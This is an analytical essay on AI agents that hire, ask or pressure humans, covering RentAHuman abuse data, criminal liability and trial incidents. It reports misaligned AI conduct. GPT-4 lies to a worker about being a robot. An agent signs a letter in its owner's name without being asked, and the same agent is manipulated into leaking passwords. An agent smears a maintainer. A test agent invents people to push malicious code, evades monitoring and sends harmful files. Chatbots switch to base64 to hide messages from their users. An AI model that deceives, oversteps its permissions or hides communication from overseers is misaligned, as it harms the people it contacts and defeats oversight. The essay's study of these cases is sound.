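In December 2026, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage but didn't say there how many tasks people had completed. It suggested hiring people to hold signs on busy corners, compare designs or test software, jobs that a human customer might want done as much as an AI agent would. In October, iProfesional described the jobs as usually short.

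The company has joined Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. On its Y Combinator page, *RentAHuman*, the company describes itself as a team of three that collects data for AI and robotics companies. Liteplo claims there that the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue in two weeks, which works out to four cents per user each month.

The page also mentions an AI-managed laundromat among the company's experiments. This could test the weak-AI argument much better than a single errand, because a laundromat needs someone to clean it, repair the machines and deal with customers day after day. But the page gives no location or results, and it doesn't specify which decisions the AI makes and which the company's staff make. It says such experiments help the company learn how agents "recover from operational failures", which suggests that some failures have occurred.

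Similar services seem to have attracted little interest. In early August 2026, the software that connects agents to Human Pages had 32 downloads a week. *humanforai*, the equivalent for a free pilot service called Human For AI, had 71.

### Abusive tasks and simple ways to catch them

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, two raters separately read all 303 tasks and marked the ones that looked like a security risk. They disagreed about 24, discussed them, and treated a task as harmless if they still couldn't agree.

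The study reports the raters' agreement as 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of tasks on which the raters agreed and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The reported figure looks too high. With 24 disagreements, p_o is 0.92. If each rater marked about one task in six, p_e is 0.72, and kappa is also about 0.72. That is still fairly good agreement, but it leaves more doubt about individual tasks.

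The raters sorted the abusive tasks into six categories:

| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information about places, people or organisations | 12 |
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 |
| Paid social-media activity | 5 |
| Sign-ups through referral links | 5 |
| Standing in for another person at work | 4 |
| Help with login codes | 1 |

These add up to 35, or 12% of the sample. Elsewhere, the study counts 51 abusive tasks, or 17%, and doesn't explain the difference.

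The largest category is also the most doubtful. One request that both raters marked as a risk was to meet a man in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. Krook quotes what appears to be the same task, an agent's request for someone to bring its user a Pepsi. The researchers worry that a harmless-looking errand can serve a harmful plan, but this is true of nearly every errand on the site.

The study cites earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelancing site. RentAHuman may have been no worse than a site where people hire people, although the definitions of abuse probably differ. The main difference is that RentAHuman invites software to post the tasks.

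Workers didn't avoid the abusive tasks. One request for accounts got 87 applications and the request for help with login codes got 79, far more than the median of 29. Some applicants may not have realised that anything was wrong. The median price for all tasks on the site was $25 per worker, although the study's summary gives this as the median cost of abuse. The medians for abusive tasks ranged from $1 for social-media activity to $60 an hour for standing in for someone else.

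The researchers found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only hints of agents doing things their users hadn't approved. They found no case of an attacker taking over someone else's agent. So a person probably planned most of these tasks.

The researchers wrote seven rules to test whether simple screening would help. Some checked for certain words, one for requests to move the conversation or payment to another service, and one for tasks with many openings and low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 tasks, of which 51 were abusive and one was harmless.

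The rules would probably do worse on new tasks, because the researchers tested them on the same 303 tasks they had studied. The rule for tasks with many low-paid places caught 34 of the 51, but it might also flag an honest survey of 200 people. The researchers admit that a sophisticated client could get around the rules. But many of the tasks were so crude that even basic screening would have removed them, and the researchers saw no sign that the site screened tasks at all.

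The sample covers only two weeks, and 57% of the tasks date from launch week, so it may be a poor guide to the site in late 2026. The researchers also couldn't see private messages between clients and workers. They can show what clients asked for, but not how often anyone carried out the tasks.

### Errands without a guilty mind

A worker who unknowingly helps with a crime has usually not committed one. In English law, which Krook analyses, most crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or knowledge. Suppose an agent hires Tom to fetch a bicycle from a hallway and take it across town. The agent tells Tom that the bicycle is the client's, but it belongs to a neighbour. Tom has taken someone else's bicycle, but he hasn't been dishonest, so he isn't a thief. If the agent hires a second person to clean the bicycle and a third to deliver it to a buyer, they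 will know even less than Tom.

If a human had sent Tom, the doctrine of innocent agency would apply. It treats the planner as the principal, the person who committed the crime, and Tom as little more than the planner's tool. Krook illustrates it with an old case, *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. She didn't know the apple was poisoned, so her husband was the one guilty of murder.

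The doctrine fails when an AI makes the plan on its own. It shifts the guilt from Tom to whoever sent him, but an AI is not a legal person and can't be guilty. If the client told the agent to steal a bicycle, the client is guilty, much as if he had sent Tom himself. But if the client only asked for a cheap bicycle and the agent decided to have Tom take the neighbour's, Tom and the client may both be innocent, which would leave nobody to convict.

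Tom's protection depends on what he knows. If he knows the essential facts, a court can convict him even though it can't convict the agent. He may also be guilty if he suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking. Krook adds that words alone can make a person an accessory, and that a human who had told Jaswant Singh Chail what his chatbot told him would probably have been one.

An agent can therefore keep its helpers innocent by telling them very little, but innocent helpers have no reason to keep quiet. If the police ask Tom about the bicycle, he can show them the messages, the payment and the address where he left it.

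### Krook's twenty combinations

Krook considers five scenarios and asks in each whether four parties would be criminally liable. The table shows his answers.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Human helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime its user didn't want | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
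| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| A group of users gives the instructions | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents work together | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

He counts one combination of the twenty with clear liability, ten where liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. He presumably includes the two "unlikely" answers in the ten and the "very unlikely" one in the nine.

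Nine out of twenty is less serious than it sounds, because five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which is never liable, just as a burglar's crowbar isn't. A conviction also needs only one guilty person, so a scenario in which three parties escape may still end with someone in prison. When a user orders a crime, for example, the user is guilty whatever happens to the developer and the helpers. If the police can't identify the user, the user escapes, but this problem exists with any anonymous criminal.

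The more serious legal gap appears when the user intended no crime and the helpers knew of none. This can happen with one agent or several, and it is the situation the weak-AI argument describes, in which the AI carries out its own plan through people. It is unclear how often this will happen. Evidence from RentAHuman's first two weeks suggests that the planners were mostly human, and existing law can deal with them if the police find them.

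### Other people the law could hold responsible

Some scholars would make the AI itself liable. Krook thinks this is impractical, because a user could respond to a punishment by opening a new chat. One proposal he discusses would group all of a user's agents into a sort of corporation tied to an identified person. A court could fine the corporation until it had no money left, which would be an effective punishment for an agent that works by hiring people.

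A second option is to hold users responsible for crimes they didn't intend. Krook compares an agent to a dangerous animal under Britain's Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper liable for harm without proof of fault. This would cover someone who released an agent with a known history of fraud. It would help less with an agent that had always behaved well, because its user would have had no warning.

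The table leaves out deployers, the people or companies that put an agent to work. Krook mentions that the law could make them strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) if their agents don't follow the law. An advantage is that the liability would fall on whoever decides whether an agent gets a credit card and how much it can spend. A company that had to pay for the neighbour's bicycle would probably set a low spending limit and check what its agents were buying. But the deployer may be an ordinary person using an agent at home, who is no better able to foresee a theft than any other user.

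Krook proposes holding developers strictly liable for harm on a very large scale, under rules similar to those for chemical manufacturers. He concedes that this may be difficult, since people still find ways around AI safeguards after many years of research. The proposal would also do little about smaller harms, such as a stolen bicycle.

He would also extend strict liability to human helpers, for risks that are common knowledge. This is his least convincing proposal, because it could punish someone like Tom, whom innocent agency rightly protects. A worker who sees only one errand often cannot find out what it is for. A duty to take reasonable care would be fairer. Krook suggests, for example, that a worker would be negligent to accept a huge transfer of money from an AI without checking. Such a duty might also make people more careful about working for agents, and so make it harder for an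 AI to find helpers.

The table also omits the marketplace, which is often in the best position to notice a problem. It can see the client's account, the task and the payment, while the worker sees only the task. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* recommends that marketplaces limit how fast an account can post, require a person to approve risky tasks, and accurately label tasks posted by software. It also recommends that they stop clients from closing a task after people have applied, unless the client pays or formally rejects the applicants. None of these measures requires a court to decide what an AI intended. British companies already have duties to prevent fraud and bribery, so a duty on marketplaces to screen tasks would not be a radical change.

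Tom would learn from an accurate label that he was working for software, but not that the bicycle belonged to someone else. A marketplace would also miss a plan if it saw only part of it. If an agent hired Tom through RentAHuman and sent the bicycle on through an ordinary courier app, neither company would see both jobs. Investigators might later connect the jobs from the payments if someone reported the theft.

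## AI agents that asked, hired or pressured people during tests and trials

Someone reading a task on RentAHuman can rarely tell whether an agent or a person thought of it, or what happened after someone accepted it. Tests and trials of AI agents are more informative because the people who run them usually record what the agent wrote and how others answered. Since 2023, agents in such trials have asked strangers for favours, hired shop staff, appealed for customers and pressured people who had rejected their work.

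### The worker who solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4

The oldest and best-known case comes from a test of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was checking whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. In one exercise, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for the solution. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

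Researchers did much of the task for GPT-4. It could not operate a browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions on the website, and a researcher also suggested using TaskRabbit. But GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. When the researchers had it reason in writing, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Even so, OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself.

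The test is evidence that an early model could reassure a suspicious worker, who presumably helped mainly for the money. It is only weak evidence that GPT-4 would have thought of hiring anyone, and the worker's part took only minutes.

### A public reading in Dolores Park

The AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, gives agents much more time. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat that the public can join. In 2025 they ran for two hours a day. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers let the agents choose their next goal, and the agents chose to write an interactive story. After the organisers hinted that this was a little unambitious, the agents readily added a person's suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people.

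The agents never managed to book a venue. OpenAI's o3, which took on the job, made up a budget and sent one email to a venue in 26 days. Two Claude models sent seven emails between them, and one venue turned out to cost $7,500. When the Oakland library didn't reply, the agents wanted to phone it but couldn't make calls, so one of them asked AI Digest's staff to do it. Ten minutes later a visitor to the chat offered to call instead, then pointed out that the agents could book online. On day 20 the staff told the agents to give up and pick a park.

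Then o3 told the others about a list of 93 contacts that had never existed. They spent four days looking for it, although several people told them it wasn't real.

The agents did better when they asked for something small. The staff said they would send someone to film the event, but the agents had to find a host. One Claude model emailed two people who had signed up to attend and asked them to host, and both agreed. Another had already asked on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. She works with a research group that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. On 18 June 2025 she read the story aloud to 23 people in Dolores Park in San Francisco. The whole effort took 33 days, according to AI Digest (2025).

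Schiavo knew that she was helping AI agents, and that was a large part of the attraction. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, she gives curiosity as her main reason for helping. She also wanted to set a precedent of people responding kindly to a harmless request from an AI, and she takes her promises seriously. While waiting for her reply, the agents had listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE". She admits that this flattered her, although she doubts that they meant it to. Of the four reasons for complying, belief fits best, but she believed in the value of the experiment more than in the agents' story.

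She also made up for many of the agents' failures. They promised her a step-by-step guide that never arrived, and a paid stranger might well have given up at that point. She sent three emails while they were offline, and the slides reached her less than an hour before the start. When one branch of the story led nowhere, she asked the agents in the chat to fix it. Most of the audience were people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, so some of them may have come because of her.

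### Shops with an agent as manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to see where they fail. In two of its vending machine trials, customers influenced the agent much more than it influenced them. The company began with Project Vend, in which a Claude model called Claudius managed a vending machine in Anthropic's office. At first Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let the staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Another machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

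In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by a Claude agent called Luna. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The hiring was unsurprising, since a shop needs someone on site and Luna has only cameras, email and a phone line.

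RetailWire reports that Luna held job interviews in video calls of five to fifteen minutes and did most of the talking. It offered jobs to about half of the applicants. It told them it was an AI only if they asked, on the grounds that volunteering this would confuse people and deter good candidates. It then failed to schedule anyone for opening day. An agent that runs a café for Andon Labs similarly recruited a barista by advertising the job, reading the applications and interviewing people by phone, according to Fortune (2026).

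Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay so that, as the company puts it, no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This also means that Luna's authority comes from Andon Labs, much as the software in *Manna* gets its authority from the restaurant chain.

Even with that authority, Luna struggled with one employee, who was late for 17 of 23 shifts and sometimes left the shop closed for hours. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

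For months, Luna responded to the employee's lateness with warnings and extra training. It had written an attendance policy when the shop opened, but the policy had dropped out of its working memory. In August, Andon Labs told Luna to search for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal only after that instruction, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. As a replacement, Luna chose a candidate who had missed the first interview.

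Luna noticed the lateness but failed at the next step in the task loop, which was to penalize it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. He also worries that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, and a more ruthless manager might not have this weakness.

Andon Market has not made a profit. When the news site SFGate visited in September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's account. The rent alone is $7,500 a month. The shop shows that an agent can recruit and direct employees for several months if a company pays them and steps in when necessary, but it doesn't show that an agent could earn the money to pay them.

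### Cass and the unsold mugs

The mathematician Hannah Fry gave an agent fewer resources and a harsher deadline. She and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built it with OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate real accounts. Fry released a video about it in May 2026, according to the blog post *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026), and the trade press covered it in November. The agent, which named itself Cass after Cassandra, had access to email, social media and a payment card, and it had about two weeks.

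Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes the tasks Fry's team gave Cass. One was to report a pothole in Greenwich, London. Cass found the right address and filed a complaint. Without being asked, it also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. Her name gave the letter some social authority, because an MP has reason to answer a constituent but little reason to answer a program.

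Cass later designed a mug with a programmer joke on it and opened an online shop without being shown how. The team then told it that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI and describing the threat. It also pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London and posted on social media, but it sold nothing.

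Fry's team made the threat, but Cass decided to ask an editor and a museum for help. Cass was honest about being an AI and asked for very little. But it was writing to people who had no particular interest in it, whereas Schiavo had seen the AI Village's request and chosen to answer. This fits the petition experiments, where the AI got most of its extra signatures from people who already agreed with the cause.

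Fry's team also tested whether a person could turn Cass against its owners. They introduced an engineer called George, who was really Fry on another phone, and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to disappear and that he could restore it only if Cass told him everything. Cass gave him its passwords and then posted them on a public website.

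An agent that works through people has to read their replies, and some may come from someone who wants to stop it. In *Freedom™*, the Major has to break into the Daemon's systems before he can send Sebeck into a trap, but a helper who wanted to sabotage Cass would only have had to tell it a made-up story. Being so easy to deceive makes an agent's plan more fragile, but it also means a criminal could take over an agent that a careful owner had set up for something harmless.

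### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

These agents put little pressure on anyone, but in February 2026 another agent pressured a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular free tool for drawing charts. He had rejected the agent's code under the project's policy on AI contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice. He did not change his mind, and the agent later posted an apology.

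The agent needed the maintainer because only a maintainer could accept its code. It had no money to offer and no official position, so it tried to damage his reputation. It is hard to establish whether the agent came up with this entirely on its own, because the person who ran it was anonymous.

*Revenge of the A.I. Bot*, a podcast interview, describes the post as the rant of a toddler who can "craft an emotionally compelling narrative". One speaker worries that people could become afraid to turn an agent down. The maintainer's refusal to give in suggests that a single crude attack may not be enough. But he and his colleagues could see that a machine had written the post. A volunteer who faced dozens of such posts, or posts that seemed to come from real users, might be more likely to give in.

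### False identities in a UK government test

A few months later, an agent did try to look like real users. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Nobody gave the agents any instructions about contacting people.

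In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of them came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent needed a maintainer to approve the code, so it researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to pressure one maintainer to agree.

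SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and tried to discredit Demir from another false account, but the maintainer refused. Separately, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems on 28 July. It stopped every run within about an hour of finding the cause.

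The agent also sent messages and files directly to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it writes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

An error in the test's instructions explains some of this behavior, because in some runs it made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. But agents also behaved this way in other runs, when they had what they needed to solve it properly. OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026).

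It is also unclear whether the agent knew that the people were real. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, leaves this uncertain, and AISI calls its evidence so far mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, the episode is weaker evidence that it would deceive someone it knew to be real. Either way, its messages reached real people, and their reactions are the more useful evidence for the weak-AI argument. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, and in August it was still working out the scope of an outside review, so most of what the public knows comes from AISI itself.

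If each run used a single model, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) involved unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages aren't reliable rates, because the runs influenced each other and not every action was aimed at a person. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

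Mythos 5 is a very capable model, so the case is little evidence of whether a much less capable one could plan something similar. It was weak only in that it lacked the authority to approve the code. The person who had that authority could inspect the code before deciding, unlike Tom with the bicycle, and people are much harder to use when they can check the whole request.

### Knowing helpers and lasting plans

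Several people knowingly helped an AI in these trials: Schiavo, the two others who offered to host, the visitor who offered to phone a library, and Luna's staff once they had started work. Almost all of this help was harmless, and the staff had a real employer behind the agent. Both maintainers refused. One knew he was dealing with an agent, while the other was approached by invented people, so their refusals don't seem to have depended on knowing an AI was involved. Both had a project to protect and a reason to look closely at the code.

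These episodes are few, and people noticed them partly because they were strange. Silence was more common than outright refusal. The library didn't answer, and the museum didn't buy Cass's mug. An agent can send more messages with little extra effort, but the AI Village's agents sent only eight emails to venues in nearly four weeks.

People who say yes may not turn up either. In June 2026 the AI Village organised another event in San Francisco, with newer models, a $1,000 budget and a week of help from Schiavo. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), which includes a summary by a Claude model that may contain errors. At that rate, an agent would need about 47 sign-ups to get ten people in a room. Paid helpers would probably be more reliable than guests at a free party.

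The agents were much better organised than in 2025. They had a venue on the first day and caught a wrong address before it reached the flyers. When Anthropic suspended access to one of the models on the day of the event, the others covered for it. But Schiavo signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and tested the room. On the night, she asked the agents to put instructions for running the show at the top of her to-do list. When one of them stopped responding, she suggested improvising, and another agent stepped in. A guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, and three agents confidently misidentified it, each as a different object. Agents that see this poorly would have trouble checking a helper's work in the room.

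Agents can therefore sustain a plan involving people for days or even months, but in the AI Village and at Andon Market someone repeatedly corrected them. Memory was a particular problem, as the AI Village's agents kept believing in a list that didn't exist and Luna forgot an existing policy. The AISI agents continued from 25 to 28 July without anyone correcting them, partly because later agents could use the accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left in public.

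## Chatbot users who acted for a chatbot without being hired

The agents in those trials had a task, and most of them asked people to help with it. Ordinary chatbots have no such task, but some users have still done unpaid work for them, such as campaigning to keep one model running or publishing texts on behalf of AI characters. Of the four reasons for complying, belief fits most of these people best, often together with affection for the chatbot.

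### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying users. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that some people needed more time to switch and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

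The users didn't get exactly what they had asked for. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that it could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, so the campaign had kept the model available for about six more months.

It is unclear how many people took part. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag on X between August 2025 and March 2026, or about 250 a day, not counting replies and reposts. There were about 6,000 participants if they averaged ten posts each, but only about 1,200 if they averaged 50. The collection also leaves out deleted posts and anyone who campaigned only elsewhere.

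Many of the campaigners may not have been attached to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that about 27% expressed some kind of attachment, such as seeing the model as a companion. About 13% mentioned relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both, so about two thirds of the posts did neither. Some paying customers objected mainly to losing the choice of model, and people would probably complain about any software that a company removed without warning.

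For others, the loss was personal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments from just after GPT-4o's removal, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and described the old model as a friend.

### Whether GPT-4o sought the campaign

GPT-4o apparently wrote some of the campaign's messages. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" reported getting quite a few messages asking for the model's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o". Roon found this "a bit hair raising".

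But this doesn't show that the model wanted to stay in service, because ChatGPT will help users write a complaint about the removal of GPT-4o just as it will help them write one about a parking fine.

The model's agreeable manner could have produced the campaign without any plan. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. *The Alignment Problem Is Upstream of the Model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that OpenAI had released the update despite its safety team's concerns, and that people who tested it came back more often. The post is an opinion piece written with AI assistance, so it is weak evidence of what happened inside the company. But it is plausible that people return to a chatbot that praises them, that some become attached to it, and that a few then campaign to keep it.

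*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher who considers this attachment a safety concern because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement. The concern doesn't depend on what the model intends. If companies tend to keep the models that users defend, models that inspire attachment will stay in service longer than equally good models that don't. The effect was limited in this case, since OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

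### Spiral Personas

Some users did much more than ask for a product back. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes people who posted on behalf of chatbot personas, characters with a name and a consistent way of talking. Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She worked by hand so that an AI wouldn't have the chance to sabotage the research.

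In a typical case, a user reported in April 2025 that their ChatGPT had "awakened". It now claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about spirals and recursion, so Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas. The user introduced the persona on Reddit. Over the following weeks, the account posted less about the user's earlier interests, and the persona seemed to write more and more of the posts.

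Some users then published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", which contain enough information to recreate a particular persona in another model. Others started websites, wrote manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

In 2025 she called these projects "a very consistent development", but when she rewrote the article for CivAI in March 2026, she said they occurred in about 30% of cases. If that is right, most of the users she studied posted about their persona but never started a project for it.

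Lopez considers whether the personas are more like friends, parasites or enemies, and thinks they most likely act as parasites without anyone having planned it. A persona that happens to get its users to spread it will become more common, even without understanding why. Chain letters spread in much the same way, because enough readers follow the instruction to copy them.

One reader questioned how much a seed passes on. If the persona depends mostly on the model and the user, a seed may only trigger something the model was already likely to do. Evolution would then have little effect, because a successful persona couldn't pass on the features that made it successful. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, asks what the comparison with parasites predicts, since people had mostly used it to describe the personas.

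The best evidence of something more deliberate is a conversation that two chatbots had through their users' Reddit accounts. The chatbots switched to base64, a simple way of encoding text, so the users presumably couldn't read what they were posting. CivAI reproduces parts of the decoded text. One message proposes three posts a day on X and one comment a day on Reddit. It also lists roles for recruits, such as "Glyph Seeder". A recruit's first task would be to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report the results.

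This looks a lot like the task loop in *Daemon*, but Lopez doesn't describe anyone who took on one of these roles, and she calls the personas' attempts so far to plan a new civilisation "very silly". A language model can write a recruitment plan because its training data contain many plans and a lot of science fiction, but it may be unable to carry one out.

### Belief, illness and role-play

A commenter on Lopez's post objected that she had described the texts in detail but hardly explained why people spread them. If they believed a conscious being was in trouble, they would naturally help. The commenter compared her account to a description of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe.

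Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism or curiosity. But she thought that the personas had also inflated users' sense of their own importance, and that users' good intentions didn't make the personas any less parasitic. The reader's explanation is probably more useful for the weak-AI argument, because it implies that an AI wouldn't have to take over people's minds if it could convince them that it was suffering and that they could help.

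Illness may explain some of the more extreme cases. Lopez lists mental illness, brain injury and heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics among the strongest predictors. One reader described having an episode from April to late June 2025. They hardly ate or slept, broke an arm without feeling pain, and felt that the AI was connected directly to their brain. When others said this sounded like mania, the reader largely agreed. The reader had also been short of sleep because of work, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the episode, made it worse or was only its subject.

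Other users may have been role-playing, knowingly or not, with a model that followed their lead. CivAI quotes someone who believed for six months that their AI might be conscious and then asked it whether any of it had been real. It answered, "We thought that's what you wanted." Lopez doubts this answer too, since the chatbot may again have told the user what they wanted to hear. She also found personas that rejected the spiral ideology and concluded that they were only mirroring their users. The same could be true of many that embraced it.

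Mirroring doesn't fully explain the themes, because people with very different interests ended up with the same ones. Anthropic had found something similar when copies of its Claude Opus 4 model talked to each other and drifted towards mysticism. The themes probably come at least partly from the models, but this doesn't mean the models have a plan.

Lopez's collection can't show how often any of this happens, because it includes only people who posted publicly. It leaves out those who tried a seed, found it silly and stopped. When a reader asked what supported her claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, Lopez said it was her own assessment, admitted she might have overstated it, and edited the post.

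### How common devoted use is

Lopez guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 cases but said she wasn't at all confident. A reader pointed her to an estimate on the blog Astral Codex Ten that AI psychosis affects between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 users. She calculated that the lower rate would mean 8,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users, which is within her range. The higher rate would mean 80,000, far above it. The two estimates also measure different things, because most of her cases didn't involve psychosis.

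Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, later interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality while using general-purpose chatbots. Such interviews can show how these beliefs develop, which Lopez could only infer from posts. They can't be used to estimate how common the experience is, because there were only nine participants and all of them already believed it had happened to them.

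We have slightly more evidence about how long people keep going. By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals, which she links to the removal of GPT-4o the previous August. The removal may be part of the reason, but paying users could use the model again for most of that time, and many people lose interest in a hobby within seven months. The other half were apparently still posting without pay after those seven months, which is much longer than any of the persuasion experiments lasted.

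### Truth Terminal and its operator

AI characters had attracted followers before 2025. A reader of Lopez's post mentioned Truth Terminal, an X account that posts text written by a language model. Andy Ayrey built it, and in 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it a one-time grant of $50,000 in Bitcoin after an exchange on X, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded By Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*.

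That October, the account promoted GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke). It told its followers, "i'm going to use this power to make you all rich." CoinDesk (2024) reported that supporters of other memecoins then sent hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of those coins to the account's wallet, hoping it would promote them too. They were paying for advertising, so their motives were very different from those of someone who mourned GPT-4o.

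Buyers seem to have cared whether an AI really wrote the posts. After the account posted a typo that looked human, GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, before partly recovering, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling got worse the longer it read posts on X.

Ayrey said that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he didn't put messages into its prompts. But he also approved the posts, which is why Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* describes the label "AI agent memecoin" for GOAT as only half true. Both of his statements can be true even if Ayrey chose the message, for example by publishing one of 20 drafts that the model wrote.

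Blockworks also guesses, without proof, that Ayrey nudged the account towards Andreessen. Ayrey had a financial interest in the account's success. He held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000, although he said he hadn't traded any. He also controlled the account's wallet. The case is fairly good evidence that a language model's posts can attract money, but poor evidence that the model could have raised or spent it without him.

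### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika.

Chail had a target, a motive and a weapon before he first talked to Sarai, according to the timeline set out by the judge who sentenced him (Hilliard (2023), in *R v Chail*). He conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, at least partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

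Sarai mostly reassured him. On 13 December, he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. On 22 December, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it told him this would be all right. According to his journal, it had also said his target would be at a castle.

But when Chail said on 11 December that he would probably die, Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, though it also agreed that they would be united in death.

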